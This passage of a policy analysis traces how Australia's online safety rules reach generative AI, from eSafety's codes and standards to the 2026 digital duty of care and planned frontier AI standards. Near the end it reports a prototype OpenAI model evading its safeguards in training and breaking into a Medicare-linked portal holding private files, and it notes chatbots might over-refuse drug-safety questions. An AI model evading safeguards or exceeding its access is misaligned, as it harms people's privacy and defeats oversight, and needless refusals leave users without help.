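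Husic, the minister responsible for the guardrails proposal, left the portfolio in May 2025. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until reviews of existing laws were complete. In its September reply to the commission, eSafety (2025) supported "building upon existing regulatory frameworks" in line with Safety by Design. It also argued that online harms reduce productivity and that safer products encourage people to adopt new technology.

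On paper, the plan was close to the regulators' July 2023 preference for existing frameworks. But the regulators had never ruled out going beyond those frameworks, and eSafety had since supported mandatory guardrails.

Critics of the plan replied that existing laws leave gaps and mostly apply only after someone has been hurt. DISR had made the same argument 15 months earlier, when it called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI and warned that relying on each sector to respond separately was already producing gaps and inconsistent protection. The government could reasonably have decided that an AI Act would cost too much or take too long, but that would not explain how laws that were inadequate in September 2024 had become adequate by December 2025. Where eSafety's codes and standards did not apply, any duty to make AI products safe before release would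 now have to come from changes to other laws, including the Online Safety Act.

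## Which of its requests have become law?

Several of eSafety's requests have become law in some form. eSafety registered binding rules for AI features in search engines and for high-risk AI generators. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a digital duty of care, a general duty on online services to protect users from serious harm. Neither seems to make a regulator check AI products before their release, the idea raised in paragraph 4.64. In November 2026 the government announced plans for something closer to that, but only for companies working on the most advanced models.

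### Codes, standards and Expectations

Three instruments under the Online Safety Act gained provisions on generative AI between September 2023 and June 2024. None needed a new Act of Parliament, so eSafety did not have to wait for DISR to finish its consultations.

The search engine code changed first. On 12 September 2023 eSafety registered the redraft it had asked for, and the code took effect on 12 March 2024. eSafety later explained that the code requires search companies to take steps to keep class 1 material, such as child sexual abuse images, out of the results their AI features return. They must also make synthetic material less accessible through search and tell users when they are interacting with AI.

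The code covers only AI that is part of a search engine. A standalone image generator normally comes under the standard for designated internet services, which eSafety registered in June 2024 and expected to take effect that December.

The standard counts a service as "high impact generative AI" if there is more than an immaterial risk that it will generate content that would be refused classification in Australia or rated X18+, the rating for sexually explicit films. The provider must stop people from using the service's AI features to produce child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. This includes regularly reviewing and testing the models and promptly adjusting them.

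The category includes image generators that can produce realistic adult pornography, but the duty eSafety describes concerns only child abuse and terrorism. A provider could therefore meet that duty even if its users made fake nudes of their adult colleagues.

On 30 May 2024 the communications minister amended the Basic Online Safety Expectations to say that services with generative AI features should take reasonable steps to build safety into the design, implementation and maintenance of those features. Services should also proactively limit how far people can use the features to produce unlawful or harmful material. The amendment put something very close to Safety by Design, eSafety's main recommendation to AI companies, into a legal instrument. But eSafety still could not fine companies for failing to meet the Expectations.

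eSafety did start asking companies about generative AI. In March 2024 it sent notices that covered generative AI in connection with terrorism and child sexual abuse, and in July 2024 it told eight providers to report every six months for two years, including on generative AI.

### How eSafety matched these rules to the guardrails

In its October 2024 submission on the proposed mandatory guardrails, eSafety argued that some of its existing rules already served a similar purpose. It matched those rules to the guardrails as follows.

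| Existing rule | Guardrails eSafety matched it to |
|---|---|
| Search engine code | 1 (accountability), 2 (risk management), 4 (testing and monitoring), 6 (informing users) and, through eSafety's power to demand compliance reports, 9 (records) |
| Designated internet services standard | 4 (testing) |
| Expectation to build safety into generative AI | 1, 2 and 4, "among others" |
| Expectation to limit harmful uses of generative AI | 2 and 3 (security and data), "among others" |
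| Reporting notices under the Expectations | 8 (transparency) |

Some of these matches are only partial. Guardrail 3 would have banned abuse material from training data, but the Expectation covers what people can do with the finished feature. Guardrail 4 would have required testing before release, but in its summary of the standard, eSafety mentions regular testing without saying that it must begin before release.

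In the table, eSafety named no match for guardrail 10, on certifying compliance before release. Of the ten guardrails, this was the closest to what eSafety had raised in 2023. When the government dropped the guardrails in December 2025, no existing online safety rule replaced guardrail 10.

A later group of industry codes extended the rules to chatbots from 9 March 2026. According to Particle.news' *Australia Registers Enforceable Online Safety Codes Targeting AI Chatbots and Harmful Content*, a news aggregator's summary, high-risk chatbots must check users' ages, and general-purpose chatbots must have controls that block sexual or self-harm conversations. eSafety warned that month that a company can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it breaches a direction to comply with a code. These codes address the risk that a chatbot's own replies will harm the person using it, which was not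 among the three misuses in the joint submission.

### From the review to the digital duty of care

The duty of care came out of the review of the Online Safety Act, which was due to report by 31 October 2024. The review concluded that the online safety framework had not kept pace with rapid changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), a government summary of the case for reform.

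The government took up one of the review's main recommendations, a legislated duty of care, before it had responded to the rest. In a 2024 speech released by the Department of Infrastructure, which handles communications policy, the minister said the duty would mean that services could no longer "set and forget". The government's full response followed on 14 April 2026, according to the department's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), a paper on how the duty might work.

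The government published draft legislation on 8 September 2026 and allowed two weeks for comments. It introduced the bill in October, and a Senate committee reported on 20 November. The government then made a deal with the Greens, a minor party whose votes it needed in the Senate. McGuirk (2026) reported in *Australia passes online safety law* that the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43.

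### What the duty requires of AI services

The September exposure draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) shows how the government meant the duty of care to work. The bill changed before the final vote, so the Act may differ in its details.

The draft requires whoever is responsible for an online service to ensure a "safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. What is reasonably practicable depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, what the company knows or ought to know, and the cost and privacy effects of reducing the risk. The final wording seems slightly different, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, quotes a requirement to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment".

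Many AI services come under the duty because they are already designated internet services. The draft also adds any service that lets users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. McGuirk's report on the final vote confirms that the law covers AI chatbots.

The draft's definitions of harm fix some weaknesses in the older complaints schemes. The draft lists grooming as seriously harmful conduct, so a friendly message can count even if it does not threaten or humiliate the child. Harm can also come from a combination of material and conduct, which could help with a machine-written pile-on in which no single post is bad enough to count as abuse.

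However, the list does not explicitly include sexual images of adults made without their consent. They might count as material intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing someone, but a man who makes a fake nude for his own use may not intend to harass anyone. The minister could add such images to the list later.

The House of Representatives added a provision about children and companion chatbots, which the independent MP Kate Chaney proposed and the government supported. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, services must protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Children may still use AI chatbots. The provision would probably not cover a homework assistant that only sounds friendly. It will be harder to decide whether it covers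 a general-purpose chatbot that a child comes to rely on without the company intending it.

### Does any duty apply before launch?

The draft requires providers to assess the risks of their services in writing, at least once a year and before any change that could introduce new risks. They must identify the reasonably foreseeable risks and the features that cause them, record what they are doing about each risk, and explain how well they expect those measures to work.

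This second requirement applies before release. For example, a messaging company that wanted to add an image generator would have to assess it first and take effective measures to deal with what it found. In 2023, eSafety had little power to require that.

The draft is less clear about completely new services. It does not expressly say that a provider must complete its first assessment before opening to the public, so a company that launched first and wrote its assessment some months later might not have broken the assessment rule. A sensible company would still do the assessment first, because the general duty would apply as soon as it began providing the service and it could be liable for risks it ought to have known about.

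Even where the duty applies before release, the company carries out the assessment alone. It must keep the assessment for six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request, but does not have to submit it before launch or wait for approval. eSafety can set requirements for the assessments, including the benchmarks companies must use, which would give it some influence over testing. This is still much weaker than regulatory oversight before release, because eSafety may see the assessment only after something has gone wrong.

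### Does it reach model developers?

The duty would apply to some companies that train models. Under the draft, a person is responsible for a service if they provide it or are able to control it day to day. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot clearly qualifies, and would have to consider risks that arise in training if they affect the chatbot.

A developer that only supplies a model to other companies probably does not qualify. Suppose one company trains an image model and licenses it to another, which runs an app in Australia. The app company owes the duty, but it did not choose the training data and may not be able to change how the model behaves. The developer made those choices but seems to owe no duty for the app unless it also has day-to-day control of it. If the developer offers the model for download on its own website, the website may itself be an online service,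 but regulating the website is a less direct way of regulating decisions made during training.

eSafety faced much the same difficulty in 2023. The duty of care makes service providers responsible for much more without turning the Online Safety Act into a law about AI development.

### New powers over fake-nude apps

Parliament has dealt more directly with apps made for creating fake nudes. Under the draft, eSafety can act if it is satisfied on reasonable grounds that an app or website was designed mainly to generate fake nude material, or is mainly used for that. It can then issue notices ordering app stores and search engines to remove the app, links to it and advertisements for it, normally within 24 hours. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists these notices among the main provisions,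 so they were still in the bill when the committee reported.

In the earlier example of the man who uploaded a colleague's photo, eSafety could have used this power against the app's distribution as soon as it learned what the app was for. It would not have needed a complaint from the colleague or even a particular picture. The power also applies to large companies, which are easier to find than many makers of such apps.

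The notice goes to the app store or search engine, not the maker, so someone who already has the app or knows the website's address can keep using it. A general-purpose image generator would also not be covered if only a small share of its users made fake nudes, even if they made a very large number. For those services, eSafety would have to rely on the general duty, under which the status of fake nudes of adults is less certain.

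The same draft makes smaller changes to the complaints schemes. eSafety could order the removal of bullying or abusive material 24 hours, instead of 48, after a complaint to the platform, and could waive that requirement if complaining to the platform risked further harm. It could also order search engines to remove links to an intimate image once it had issued a removal notice for it.

### Penalties and commencement

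The bill the government introduced had a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The deal with the Greens raised the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue, so a company with revenue of A$100 billion could be fined up to A$5 billion.

McGuirk describes the percentage as an increase from the original figure, while Information Age gives the maximum as A$109 million "or up to 5 per cent". The difference hardly matters for the largest companies but could matter a great deal for a small AI service, since 5% of a small revenue is not much of a deterrent.

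The Greens also secured a right for people to sue companies for harm. This could help people whose cases eSafety does not pursue, but suing a global technology company is expensive and slow. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said low-risk small businesses would not be covered by the legislation, giving a café's website as an example (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

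Under the draft, the powers over fake-nude apps begin the day after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act. The duty of care begins a year after assent. If the final Act kept this timetable, companies will owe the duty from late November 2027 at the earliest.

The new regime will then replace the existing codes, standards and Expectations, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. This carries some risk for AI regulation because the designated internet services standard requires high-impact AI providers to test their models for particular kinds of output, whereas the duty of care requires them to do what is reasonable. eSafety could restore the specific tests through its requirements for risk assessments. If it does not, the law on generative AI could become broader but less precise.

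### The American objections

The United States government opposed the law, mainly because of its effect on American companies and free speech. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the US embassy's September comment on the draft, which criticised "rigid, one-size-fits-all" design rules such as compulsory chronological feeds. On 24 November, Ambassador David Brat added that the law would disproportionately burden American companies, and that vaguely defined harms combined with very large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

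Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already rejected the free speech argument in October, saying Australians would be able to decide what they saw "rather than someone in the United States deciding" for them.

That is a good answer about feeds, because a person who can turn off an algorithm has more choice than before. It does not address the vague definitions, which Mallesons also thought might chill expression. The draft's list of serious harms includes material that "encourages" a criminal offence or "instructs" illicit drug use. A cautious chatbot company might refuse questions about drug safety from people trying to avoid an overdose. By November the bill excluded some material from the duty, and how often companies refuse such questions will depend partly on how well those exclusions are written.

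Opposition leader Angus Taylor promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election, which could be only months after the duty takes effect.

### The AI standards announced in November 2026

Two weeks before Parliament passed the duty of care, the government announced a separate set of rules for AI developers. On 10 November, Albanese said the government would legislate mandatory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and set up a regulator to enforce them. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to:

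- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- rapidly notify the government of incidents.

The planned legislation would let the regulator seek significant penalties. It was not yet law when it was announced, so it placed no duty on anyone at that time.

The immediate cause was a security breach that had little to do with online abuse. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and broke into a health statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, reaching a section that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day. The government commissioned a rapid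 review that month and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

The incident is strong evidence for acting before release. In one respect it is stronger than anything eSafety offered in 2023, when the agency was worried about what people would do with a finished product. The model in this incident caused harm during training, when there was no public service for the Online Safety Act to regulate and no user to complain about.

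The planned standards would also apply directly to developers, and with outside evaluation, a company would no longer be the only judge of its own model. It is not yet clear whether evaluators would have to finish before release, or whether the regulator could stop a release if the evaluators found a serious problem. Paragraph 4.64 left both questions open, among others.

eSafety did not recommend a new regulator in 2024. It warned that a standalone body enforcing an AI Act could duplicate existing rules. The November plan should overlap less with eSafety's work than the AI Act that DISR had considered, because it targets frontier companies and mostly covers security and incidents. A company like OpenAI would still probably answer to the new regulator for its models and to eSafety for its chatbot. The narrower scope also leaves a gap, because a fake-nude app does not need a frontier model,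 and the developer of an older or smaller image model might have no obligations under either law.
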